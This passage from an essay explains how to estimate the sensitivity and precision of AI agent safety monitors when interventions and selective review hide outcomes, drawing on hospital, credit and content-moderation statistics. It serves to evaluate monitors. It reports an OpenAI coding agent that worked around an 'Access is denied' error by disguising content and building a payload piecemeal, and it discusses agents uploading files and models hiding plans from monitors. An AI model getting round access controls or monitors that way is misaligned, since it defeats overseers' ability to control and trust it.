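Ansari and colleagues argue that an intervention's effect does not depend on the prediction model and often stays stable, so a hospital may need to estimate it only once. Relying on a single estimate seems less safe for AI agents. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model critic that predicted when an agent would fail and intervened. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on existing records. Yet its interventions lowered one agent model's success rate by 26 percentage points and left another's almost unchanged, because they rescued some failing runs but disrupted others that would have succeeded. These were failures to complete a task, not safety harms, but they suggest that a developer should estimate the effect again after changing the agent's underlying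 model. The results also contradict the assumption that an intervention never does damage. If an intervention causes a run to fail that would have succeeded, the critic's false alarm looks like a correct prediction.

Ansari and colleagues tested their formulas on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians, in four scenarios. In the simplest, the hospital introduces a new treatment together with the model. In the most complicated, the treatment already exists, patients without an alert become less likely to receive it, and something else, such as a new laboratory test, also increases its use. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and observed precision by about 65%. For a monitor with the worked example's true rates, errors of that size would make 80% sensitivity look like 48%, and 40% precision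 look like 14%. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios.

The test was favourable, though, because the simulated clinicians in every scenario gave no weight to information that only they could see. In a real hospital, clinicians' use of such information would be the main source of error. The formulas also cover only one yes-or-no prediction per patient, while an agent session may contain hundreds of verdicts, and each block can change what the agent does next.

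### Tracking accuracy over time

Many developers mainly want to know whether a monitor is getting worse. A common tool for this is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The developer sets a minimum acceptable precision, say 40%, and keeps a running total. Each flagged case that ends in harm subtracts 0.6 from the total, and each flagged case that ends without harm adds 0.4. If precision is 40%, the additions and subtractions cancel out on average. If it falls to 30%, the total rises by an average of 0.1 per flag, or about 100 over 1,000 flags, while chance alone would typically move it by about 15.

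Nobody knows when a decline will begin, so the chart uses the largest rise from any possible starting point. It raises an alarm when this rise passes a control limit. The developer sets the limit to keep false alarms rare, for example a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

This calculation fails when interventions prevent harm. If the intervention prevents 90% of harm in flagged cases, observed precision is 4% and the total rises by 0.36 per flag from the day of launch. The alarm goes off almost immediately, although nothing is wrong with the monitor.

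Feng and colleagues correct the chart with inverse probability weighting. They track what happens without the intervention by using the flagged cases that did not receive it and weighting each one to also represent similar cases that did. Suppose clinicians leave one in ten flagged patients untreated. A bad outcome in an untreated patient then counts as ten, so it changes the total by 0.4 − 10, or −9.6. Every other flagged patient adds 0.4. If the true precision is 40%, an average of four in every hundred flagged patients are untreated and have a bad outcome, so the total stays level on average.

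Weighting makes the chart much noisier. In this example, the weighted total varies about four times as much per flag as it would if no outcomes were prevented, so the developer needs about 16 times as many flags to detect the same decline.

The weights are exact if the hospital assigns treatment at random with known probabilities. Otherwise, it must estimate them during an initial phase in which clinicians use the model and evaluators learn how they respond. Evaluators can trust the estimates only if patients who look alike in the data are sometimes treated and sometimes not, and if the decision to treat is unrelated, among such patients, to how they would have fared without treatment. The hospital must also watch for changes in clinicians' habits, which would make the weights out of date.

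Feng and colleagues compared charts in twelve simulated settings based on their hospital readmission model. In each, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their risk of readmission changed suddenly. The settings varied by whether the change affected treated or untreated outcomes, whether it was 10 or 20 percentage points, and whether it affected everyone, a subgroup the evaluators had defined in advance, or a subgroup they had not defined correctly.

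The paper describes the uncorrected chart as "highly erratic". It was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected everyone, but in some other settings it was among the slowest. Its speed is weak evidence that it works well, because precision had already appeared to drop when the model was deployed, so the chart was partly responding to the deployment. Among the corrected charts, the one with the strictest of the three criteria, which checked for over-confident predictions, was consistently the best at detecting the change.

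Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected treated patients' outcomes, but slowed it when the change affected untreated patients' outcomes, because clinicians left more patients untreated when they decided for themselves, which provided more data on that group. The simulations also assumed that errors in the estimated weights were negligible, and a real hospital could not safely assume that.

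A simpler method is to chart only untreated cases. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can work if the chart tracks how often the outcome occurs at each level of predicted risk, instead of overall accuracy. The method assumes that, among cases with the same prediction, treatment decisions are unrelated to what would have happened without treatment, or that any bias from those decisions stays constant over time. When they tested the chart on past records for a model that predicts nausea after surgery, it raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun around May. By then the pandemic had changed which patients were having surgery, and the hospital had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. Either could have caused the alarm.

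They then simulated clinicians with different levels of trust in a model. At the highest level, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This high trust greatly delayed detection when the change in risk was concentrated among high-risk patients, because hardly any of them remained untreated. Trust made little difference when low-risk patients' risk also changed. A developer who charted only the cases that a safety monitor cleared could therefore notice those cases becoming more dangerous, but could not detect a change confined to flagged cases.

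### Why automatic blocking defeats the adjustment

Weighting works in hospitals to the extent that clinicians sometimes ignore alerts. But Feng and colleagues note that overlap is more likely to fail when the model is more accurate. Clinicians who trust an accurate model follow its advice more consistently, which leaves fewer exceptions to learn from.

An automatic block stops every flagged case, so the chance that a flagged case goes untreated is zero, and its weight, one divided by that chance, is undefined. A larger log does not help, because each additional flagged case is also blocked. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes the same problem in hospitals that use a fixed rule, such as offering support to every patient whose readmission score is above 10. Evaluating the model only on patients who received no support gives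 a biased sample, and weighting cannot correct the bias because the rule alone determines who receives support. In the worked example, removing the treated cases would leave 98,000 cleared cases and no flagged ones.

Anthropic's auto mode comes close to this. Its fast first stage flags many commands that run anyway because the slower second stage clears them. Their outcomes can show whether the second stage was right to clear them, but they provide little evidence about the commands it blocked, which it rated as more dangerous. Commands that scored just below a blocking threshold are also limited as evidence, because they may resemble those just above it, but an evaluator would have to extrapolate to those far above it.

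Auto mode also brings in the user after repeated blocks, and a monitor with that feature could let the user approve a flagged command. Some flagged cases would then go untreated, but users would tend to approve the commands they knew were safe. Suppose users let 200 of the 2,000 flagged cases in the worked example proceed, and only 4 of those were harmful. Weighting each of the 200 by ten to represent all 2,000 would put precision at 2%, when the true figure is 40%. Overlap would appear to have been restored, and an analyst could not detect the mistake from the log unless it recorded what the users knew.

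Alerts that leave the decision to a person, such as those OpenAI sends customers for some kinds of request, are closer to the hospital case. Customers will ignore some alerts, and if their reasons for doing so are unrelated to the danger or are recorded in the data, weighting may give a reasonable estimate. A hard block leaves no flagged cases that went ahead, so the developer would have to create some, for instance by letting through a small random share, or rely on a harm rate from outside the log.

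## Why a monitor whose misses go unchecked looks complete

Blocking a flagged case hides whether it would have ended in harm. A cleared case goes ahead, but any harm enters the record only if somebody notices it. Suppose the developer in the worked example has reviewers read all 2,000 flagged cases, and they can always tell from a transcript whether the case would have ended in harm. Nobody reads the 98,000 cleared cases. The record then contains 800 harmful cases, all of which the monitor flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 80%.

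The record also contains 1,200 harmless cases, all flagged, which implies a false positive rate of 100%. That is obviously wrong, and many developers would fix it by counting the cleared cases as harmless. This gives the correct false positive rate, 1.2%, but leaves sensitivity at 100% because it assumes that the monitor missed nothing. Precision is correct at 40% either way, since it depends only on flagged cases.

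Banks have a similar gap in their records, because they learn whether applicants would repay only by lending to them. Evaluating a credit score on past borrowers alone is called the "known good-bad" approach. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that this approach can be highly misleading when the bank will use the score on everyone who applies.

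### How much the record leaves open

Let U be the number of harmful cases among the 98,000 that the monitor cleared. Sensitivity is 800 / (800 + U), which ranges from 100% if U is 0 to about 0.8% if U is 98,000. Reviews of flagged cases provide no information about U, so any figure in this range is equally consistent with the record.

Plausible assumptions still leave a wide range. With almost any working monitor, cleared cases will have a lower harm rate than flagged ones. Because the harm rate among flagged cases is 40%, this only limits U to 39,200 and raises the minimum sensitivity to 2%. To show that the monitor catches at least half of all harm, the developer would need evidence that U is no more than 800, or about one cleared case in 120.

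*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that the most favourable assumption for an existing algorithm is that it was right about every case with a missing outcome. A developer who counts unread cleared cases as harmless is making this assumption. It is useful for testing a replacement, because one that makes fewer errors under it must make fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes are. But it also counts every case that only the replacement flags as a false alarm, including any the current monitor wrongly cleared, so the replacement can come out ahead only by removing enough of the existing false alarms.

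Without such a clear win, it may not even be possible to tell from the record which of two models is better. In an example from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), outcomes are known for a quarter of cases, and these known outcomes are split evenly between yes and no. One model always predicts yes and another always predicts no, so each is wrong on half of the known cases. If every hidden outcome is no, the model that always predicts no is wrong on only 12.5% of all cases and the other on 87.5%. If every hidden outcome is yes, these figures swap. More data of the same kind would not show which model is better.

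### The Begg–Greenes correction

The sensitivity estimate improves if reviewers read even a few cleared cases. Suppose they happen to open 1,960 of them, or 2%, and find 4 harmful ones. Among the cases they read, sensitivity is 800 of 804, or 99.5%. This is still far too high, because they read every flagged case but only 2% of the cleared ones.

Begg and Greenes's correction scales each group back up to its full size:

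1. Take the share of reviewed flagged cases that are harmful and multiply it by the number of flagged cases. Here, 40% of 2,000 is 800.
2. Take the share of reviewed cleared cases that are harmful and multiply it by the number of cleared cases. Here, 4 / 1,960 of 98,000 is 200.
3. Divide the estimated harm in flagged cases by the estimated total. Here, 800 / 1,000 is 80%.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the method to a heart scan that 2,688 patients received. Only 471 of them then had angiography, an invasive test that establishes whether a patient has coronary artery disease. Of the 200 patients with confirmed disease, 195 had a positive scan, so sensitivity appeared to be 97.5%. But doctors had sent 30% of patients with a positive scan for angiography and only 3% of those with a negative one. The correction lowered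 sensitivity to 81.9% and raised specificity, the share of healthy patients with a negative scan, from 14% to 59%.

The method assumes that the reviewed cases in each group are representative of that group. If reviewers favour certain cases, an evaluator can still use the method if the log records what the reviewers based their choices on. For example, if reviewers open more cases from new accounts, the evaluator can make separate estimates for new and old accounts and add them together. With many such features, the groups become too small, so statisticians instead fit a model that predicts each unreviewed case's chance of harm. They can also use inverse probability weighting, which weights each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of review.

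Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model with a true sensitivity of 75%. Its sensitivity appeared to be 85% when checks favoured cases far from the model's decision threshold, which are easy to classify, and 63% when checks favoured cases near the threshold. Weighting the checked cases restored the 75% in both simulations, but the researchers knew each case's exact chance of being checked.

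The corrected figure can also depend on a handful of cases. In the worked example, finding 2 harmful cleared cases instead of 4 would give a sensitivity of 89%, and finding 8 would give 67%. With 4, a standard 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from about 61% to 94%. If reviewers had opened only 490 cleared cases, more than a third of the time they would have found no harm and calculated a corrected sensitivity of 100%.

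*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had found no false negatives among the patients it checked, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. In the paper's simulations of 5,000 patients, with a tenth of them checked, AUROC estimates were about as imprecise as those from a fully checked study of 100 patients. Checking only some cases is especially likely to turn up no misses when the monitor is good, because there are few to find.

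### When reviewers know more than the log

Reviewers usually open a cleared case for a reason, such as a customer complaint or a colleague's remark that an agent was behaving oddly. If nobody records the reason, the evaluator sees only that someone opened the case.

Suppose reviewers opened 1,960 cleared cases and, because of tips, found 40 of the 200 harms the monitor had missed. The Begg–Greenes correction would multiply 40 by 50 to estimate 2,000 misses, putting sensitivity at 29%. Suppose instead that the reviewers opened sessions from engineers they knew well, who rarely cause trouble, and found only 1 harmful case. The correction would then estimate 50 misses and a sensitivity of 94%. The monitor is the same in both examples, and the log might look much the same too.

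Unrecorded information can also mislead a model trained on reviewed cases. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms which heart patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow. The models' AUROC was 0.74 to 0.77 among patients whom doctors had sent for invasive testing, but only 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing, among untested patients.

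The researchers' explanation is that doctors test a patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram only when something else worries them, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal reading can therefore become a sign of disease, and the model learns a rule that fails for untested patients. The comparison between the two groups isn't exact, because untested patients had no test results and the researchers judged them by later heart attacks, deaths and similar events. But a simulation without this complication produced the same kind of failure. A safety monitor trained on reviewed sessions could similarly learn that bland-looking sessions are dangerous, because reviewers open those only after a tip.

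Sometimes reviewers never open a certain kind of case, so there is nothing to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests assuming that experts are right when they almost always pass over a type of case. The paper develops this idea with data from a child maltreatment hotline, whose staff decide which calls to investigate. The assumption may be reasonable for experienced staff who consider every call, though the paper acknowledges that experts may share a misconception. It seems a poor fit for cleared cases that no human has considered, because there it would amount to trusting the monitor and would produce the 100% again.

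A more cautious approach is to state how different the unread cases could be. Mansouri does this by limiting the ratio between the odds of an outcome in hidden cases and in observed cases with the same recorded features. Applied to the original example, where reviewers opened 1,960 cleared cases and found 4 harmful ones, this gives the following ranges, leaving aside the chance error in the 4:

| Largest allowed difference in odds | Missed harms | Sensitivity |
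|---|---:|---:|
| None | 200 | 80% |
| Twofold | 102 to 395 | 67% to 89% |
| Fivefold | 43 to 976 | 45% to 95% |
| No limit | 4 to 96,044 | 0.8% to 99.5% |

The data can't show which row is right, so the developer has to judge from how reviewers choose cases. A twofold limit would be hard to defend if reviewers mostly follow tips. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, derive bounds for a broad family of such limits, including bounds on sensitivity. They also suggest reporting the point at which a conclusion stops holding. In the worked example, the claim that the monitor catches at least half of all harm holds until the odds of harm are about four times as high in unread cleared cases as in read ones. Readers can then decide whether a difference that large is plausible. Both methods require overlap, so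 neither works if reviewers never open cleared cases.

Checking more cases narrows the range, but some cases narrow it more than others. For a fixed model and loss threshold, Mansouri ranks hidden cases by how uncertain each outcome is and how much it would change the model's measured loss, relative to the resources needed to check it. In loan data with some known repayments deliberately hidden, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, while revealing the same number at random removed 16%. The study measured the average of a model's largest losses, so the gain for sensitivity could differ.

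### Using differences between reviewers

When several people make the same kind of decision, one may leave a case unexamined that another would have examined. *The Selective Labels Problem* used this in a method called contraction. Suppose judges receive cases at random, and the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear in court. To estimate what would happen if a model chose 80 defendants to release, the evaluator removes the 10 released defendants whom the model rates as riskiest. If 7 of those 10 had failed to appear, 11 failures remain, or 11% of all cases. The evaluator can compare this rate with that of a judge who releases 80% of defendants.

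Contraction cannot estimate results for a model that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. It also works best if the model would have detained the same 10 people as that judge, since nobody knows how those 10 would have behaved if released. Rambachan and colleagues point out that the method picks a single value from a range of values that all fit the data.

The closest equivalent for AI agents is a team of people who approve or deny an agent's commands. Contraction could estimate how much harm would get past a monitor that approved fewer commands than the most permissive person. This estimate is not enough to calculate sensitivity, because the harm the denied commands would have caused is still unknown.

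Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out more general conditions for learning from such differences. In terms of a review team, they are:

- Reviewers must differ in how often they check cases.
- Which reviewer gets a case must be unrelated to its true outcome or to any unrecorded information about it, at least among cases with the same recorded features.
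- The choice of reviewer can affect whether anyone learns the outcome, but not the outcome itself.

Suppose two reviewers each receive 10,000 cleared cases at random. Alice opens 1,000 and finds 6 harmful ones, while Bob opens 3,000 and finds 10. Both choose cases that look suspicious, so the harm rates among the cases they open, 0.6% and 0.33%, overstate the rate among all cleared cases. Bob opened 2,000 more cases than Alice and found only 4 more harmful ones, a rate of 0.2%. Applying that rate to all 98,000 cleared cases gives 196 misses and a sensitivity of 80%, close to the true figures.

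This calculation works if Bob's extra checks are effectively a random sample. If he opens the cases that Alice found only slightly less suspicious, 0.2% is too high. Chen and colleagues show that the three conditions guarantee an exact answer only with a further assumption about how unrecorded information affects checking or outcomes, for example that it raises every reviewer's chance of opening a case by the same amount. They think such assumptions are often implausible.

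Without one, the data give only a range. Bob's reviews show that at least 10 of 10,000 cleared cases are harmful, and there could be as many as 7,010 if every case he left unread is harmful too. Alice's reviews don't narrow this range, because her limits are wider. Ignoring chance error, the monitor's sensitivity is therefore between about 1% and 89%. The upper limit rules out any claim that the monitor catches nearly everything. But to raise the lower limit much, a reviewer would have to read almost all the cases they received.

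Reviewers may also differ in more than thoroughness. Some methods require that stricter judges be, on average, stricter towards every defendant. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* examines how this requirement can fail when judges observe and interpret evidence differently. A safety team with a biologist and a security engineer could easily have this problem, since each might open more cases in their own field and neither would be more thorough across all cases.

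An AI monitor's review pipeline has useful variation if reviewers have some discretion over which cleared or borderline cases to open and a rota or random queue assigns the cases. The log must also record who received each case, including cases nobody opened. Sending biology cases to the biologist is sensible for safety but spoils the comparison between reviewers. If reviewers see only flagged cases, the pipeline has no useful variation for finding misses, however many reviewers there are.

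### Checking the monitor against a second source

Another way to find misses is to compare the monitor's flags with problems that were detected independently. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For a monitor, the second catch could be harms that people report.

Suppose the monitor flagged 800 harmful cases, and people report 50 real harms, 40 of which the monitor had flagged. If reported harms are typical of all harms, the monitor's sensitivity is about 40 / 50, or 80%, and the total number of harms is about 800 / 0.8, or 1,000. In general, the estimate is the number of harms flagged times the number reported, divided by the number both flagged and reported. With only 50 reports, the total could be anywhere from about 900 to 1,200 from chance error alone.

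The estimate is too low if the same features make a harm easy for both people and the monitor to notice. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 harms are obvious and 400 are subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, which again makes 800. If people report 50 harms, all of them obvious, the monitor will have flagged all 50. The estimated total is then 800 × 50 / 50, or 800, which leaves out the 200 harms the monitor missed. More reports of obvious harms would make this estimate look more certain without correcting it.

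Reports can also make a monitor appear to catch less than it does, because people can report only harms that occur, and interventions prevent 90% of the harm in flagged cases. If people report 5% of the harms that do occur, they will report about 4 of the 80 in flagged cases and 10 of the 200 in cleared cases. The monitor then appears to have caught 4 of 14, or 29%, the same figure an evaluator would get by scoring it against observed harms. Reports are therefore easier to interpret when the monitor reviews actions after the fact and prevents little.

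### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents is a real example of such a comparison. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a monitor built with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews each full session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, or records of what an agent did. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed.

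We can learn little from these figures about how much the monitor missed. Humans see only the cases it flags as suspicious, which protects employees' privacy but leaves the rest unread. If there were 20 million trajectories and one in 10,000 contained misbehaviour that the monitor missed, there would be 2,000 misses. Even if all 1,000 alerts were correct, sensitivity would be only a third. If the rate were one in a million, there would be only 20 misses. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the false negative rate on this traffic, and that doing so would take more targeted tests and simulated attacks.

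The agreement with employee reports is somewhat reassuring, but how much so depends on the number of reports, which Tarre doesn't give. If the monitor caught 50 out of 50 reported incidents, that would be hard to explain with a sensitivity below about 94% on such cases, while 5 out of 5 would be compatible with a sensitivity of 55%. The extra incidents that the monitor found show that employees miss some, but not how often the monitor does.

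Employees also probably report the more conspicuous cases. In one incident, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including disguising suspicious content and building a payload in small steps. Someone who read the whole session would probably notice this, and so would a monitor, but both might miss an agent that quietly misread its instructions and changed the wrong file.

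When OpenAI announced the system, one commenter objected that employee reports are a low bar and asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it, since otherwise serious alerts might be rare only because the tests were weak. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system replied that a model would have to come up with such an attack itself. The researcher said that current models seem to reveal their plans in their written reasoning and to have little control over that reasoning, so in the near term the monitor should catch a model planning to evade it. The researcher added that testing the monitor against models trained to obscure their reasoning was a high priority.

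The reply is reasonable for deliberate evasion, at least while models' reasoning stays readable, but it does not cover misses that involve no plan, such as auto mode's mistakes about consent. An agent that makes the same mistake about the user's consent has no plan to hide in its reasoning.

The researcher also said that OpenAI checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. Their disagreements could provide a second list, but models from the same company may well miss the same cases, which would make the estimate too favourable. A source that doesn't read the transcript would provide a better second list. For example, OpenAI has caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet, and network logs could reveal uploads even when nothing in the session looked suspicious.

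## Auditing random samples of cleared and flagged cases

The simplest way to find out how much a monitor misses is to have people read a random sample of cleared cases. Because the cases are chosen at random, nobody has to guess why reviewers opened one and not another, so the main assumption of the Begg–Greenes correction holds.

In the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 of the 98,000 cleared cases would contain about two harmful ones. Scaling up gives an estimated 2 / 1,000 × 98,000 = 196 missed cases. If reviewers have also read all 2,000 flagged cases and found 800 harmful ones, the estimated sensitivity is 800 / (800 + 196), or about 80%.

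This is the right answer, but two is a very small number to base it on. A 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 24 to 708, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 53% to 97%. Reading more cases narrows the range:

| Cleared cases read | Harmful cases found | 95% interval for misses | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 1 | 5 to 1,092 | 42% to 99% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 24 to 708 | 53% to 97% |
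| 5,000 | 10 | 94 to 360 | 69% to 89% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 120 to 303 | 73% to 87% |

If reviewers read a random 200 of the 2,000 flagged cases and found 80 harmful, precision would be between about 33% and 47%. That uncertainty alone would move the sensitivity only between 77% and 82%, so reviewers should spend most of their time on cleared cases.

### How rarity drives the cost

*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) gives a rule for evaluators who sample from all traffic. The number of labels they need is proportional to R(1 − R) / (w²ε), where R is the sensitivity, w is the margin of error they will accept and ε is the share of cases that are harmful. With the worked example's 80% sensitivity and 1% harm rate, a standard error of 5 percentage points requires about 6,400 labels. If harm were ten times rarer, the same precision would require 64,000.

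Social media companies have the same difficulty. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, without defining accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that accuracy should mean precision and recall. The keyword filter they built for comments on news sites was nearly 95% accurate but removed only 33% of the toxic comments.

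They also calculated how many randomly chosen items a platform must label to estimate a violation rate to within 20% of its value. It needs 865 labels if the rate is 10%, 9,508 if it is 1% and 95,941 if it is 0.1%. By the same formula, estimating the 0.2% harm rate among the worked example's cleared cases would take about 47,000 labels, or roughly 32,000 after adjusting for the pool of only 98,000 cases.

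A small audit can also find no misses and so suggest a perfect score, as in the cervical cancer study that Cronin and Vickers describe. In the worked example, about 13% of samples of 1,000 would contain no misses. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found the same problem in lawsuits, where one side searches a huge archive for relevant documents and must show that the search was thorough. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own work and report only a single figure have a perverse incentive to take smaller samples, because a smaller sample is less likely to include something they missed.

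The remedy is to report an interval. Webber found that the usual formula, which assumes a symmetrical bell curve, often gives intervals that miss the true value too frequently. The method he recommends uses the reviewed samples to simulate many plausible counts of relevant documents in the retrieved and unretrieved groups. It calculates recall for each simulated pair and reports the middle 95% of the results. If reviewers find no relevant documents in the unretrieved sample, this method gives a wide interval instead of a perfect score.

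### Sampling by risk score

Reviewers find more of the misses if they sample suspicious-looking cleared cases more heavily. This doesn't bias the estimate as long as every case has some chance of selection and the evaluator knows that chance. The evaluator can then estimate the total number of misses with Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 estimator, which weights each miss found by the inverse of its probability of selection.

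Suppose the 5,000 cleared cases with the highest risk scores contain 180 of the 200 misses. Reviewers read 500 of these cases and 500 of the other 93,000. They find about 18 harmful cases in the first group, each of which counts as 10 in the estimate. They usually find none in the second group, where each would count as 186. The standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 73, compared with 140 for a plain random sample of 1,000.

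The estimate is right on average, but individual audits can be far off. In about nine audits out of ten, reviewers find no harmful cases in the second group and estimate around 180 misses. In about one out of ten, they find a harmful case there, which adds 186 to the total. Evaluators should not discard such a case as a fluke, because these occasional jumps are what make the average estimate include the 20 misses that the score failed to pick out.

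Wei and colleagues divided content into more groups by score, labelled a few items in each, and then labelled more from the groups that mixed violating and acceptable content. In their simulations, the best version halved the labelling needed. On six Reddit forums it saved 15% to 42%, although they had trained the scoring model on a different forum. They say a poor scoring model makes the method less efficient but cannot bias the results, since people still decide the labels.

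### Pinterest's daily audit

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used a more elaborate version every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Each item gets a sampling weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

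Here C is the number of views the item received that day, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the chance of selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε is a floor that keeps every item eligible, however low its score. Items with no score yet get a substitute score, such as the day's median, so that new content is also eligible for the audit. An item's chance of selection on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

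A language model then labels the sampled items, with Y equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The system estimates the violating share of views with a ratio based on Hansen and Hurwitz's 1943 estimator, which is the counterpart of Horvitz–Thompson for samples in which the same item can come up more than once:

estimated share = sum of (C × Y / p) / sum of (C / p)

The numerator estimates the views of violating content and the denominator estimates all views. When both exponents are 1, the views cancel out and each sampled item counts in proportion to 1 / (s + ε). An item with a score of 0.5 has a weight of about 2, and one with a score of 0.01 has a weight of about 100. A safety team could use the same formula with C set to 1 so that every conversation counts equally.

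Large weights make the estimate less precise, and Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size. If a is each item's weight in the bottom line, C / p, the effective sample size is (sum of a)² / (sum of a²). With equal weights, it equals the number of items. If 99 items have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, it is about 4, because the one heavily weighted item dominates the result.

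A developer can therefore weight risk too heavily. Dobi and colleagues tested this by drawing samples of 10,000 from 300,000 simulated items, 0.5% of which were violations. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising it to 4 brought the share of violations in the sample to a fifth, but it also reduced the effective sample size to about 1% of the actual one, so the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. They recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations. In production, sampling by risk as well as views raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

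Risk scores also go out of date as content changes. This makes the estimate less precise but leaves it unbiased, because the system divides by the same probability it used to draw each item. If the scores no longer detect a kind of violation, the system samples those violations less often but gives each one more weight. In the example with 5,000 suspicious cases, suppose the scores drift until that group contains only 100 of the 200 misses. The estimate still averages 200, but its standard error rises from 73 to about 140, which is no better than a plain random sample.

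Dobi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they degraded the scores in their simulation. In the most severe case, the interval became 63% wider, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. The effective sample size hardly changed, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem. The share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, and Pinterest's dashboards track that share as well.

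### Mistakes in the labels

All of these calculations assume that the labels are correct, but an evaluator who knows the labeller's error rates can correct for its mistakes. Let θ be the true share of harmful cases, r the labeller's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. Then:

- measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)
- θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

The second line is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

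The labeller's false positives distort the estimate more than its missed violations do. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content is violating and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the measured violations are false. If the labeller also catches 90% of the real violations, the measured share is 90% too high. Missing a tenth of the violations can lower the estimate by only a tenth, but the error from false positives has no such limit. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling instructions mainly to avoid false positives.

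Suppose that a language model labels all 98,000 cleared cases in the worked example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It marks 180 of the 200 harmful cases and 978 harmless ones as harmful. If the developer counted all 1,158 as harmful, they would estimate the monitor's sensitivity at 41%, when it is actually 80%.

The correction recovers the 200 if the developer knows f exactly. But if the developer estimated f from 1,000 harmless cases, of which the labeller got 10 wrong, f could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected number of misses would then range from about 770 to less than zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports four corrected rates for a film catalogue, three of which were negative because only three labels were available for estimating the grader's specificity (one minus f).

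Prediction-powered inference, a newer alternative, takes the language model's measured share for all the cases and subtracts the average difference between its labels and people's labels on a random subset. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also cover a tuned version that relies less on the language model when its labels are less informative.

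For rare harms, though, both methods may improve the estimate only slightly or even make it less precise. Suppose people read a random 1,000 of the cleared cases and the same language model labels every cleared case. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, the standard error for the number of misses is about 350 with Rogan–Gladen and 310 with basic prediction-powered inference. Using only the people's labels would lower it to 140, and the tuned version of prediction-powered inference would lower it slightly further, to 130.

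In this example, the language model would be better used to choose which cases reviewers read. Reviewers could read all 1,158 cases that it marked, which contain 180 of the 200 misses, and a random sample of the rest. The model's false positives would then take up reviewers' time without affecting the estimate.

Both the correction and the choice of cases to validate depend on where the error rates come from. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when an evaluator measures a grader's error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for another's. On biology questions, one grader's r − f was 0.18 for the first model and 0.53 for the second, and a corrected comparison that used shared error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A safety team would take a similar risk if it measured its labeller's error rates on textbook attacks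 and applied them to cleared traffic, which has no obvious attacks left. Pinterest avoids this by having people label a random part of the same sample that the language model labels.

### Keeping the flag out of the label

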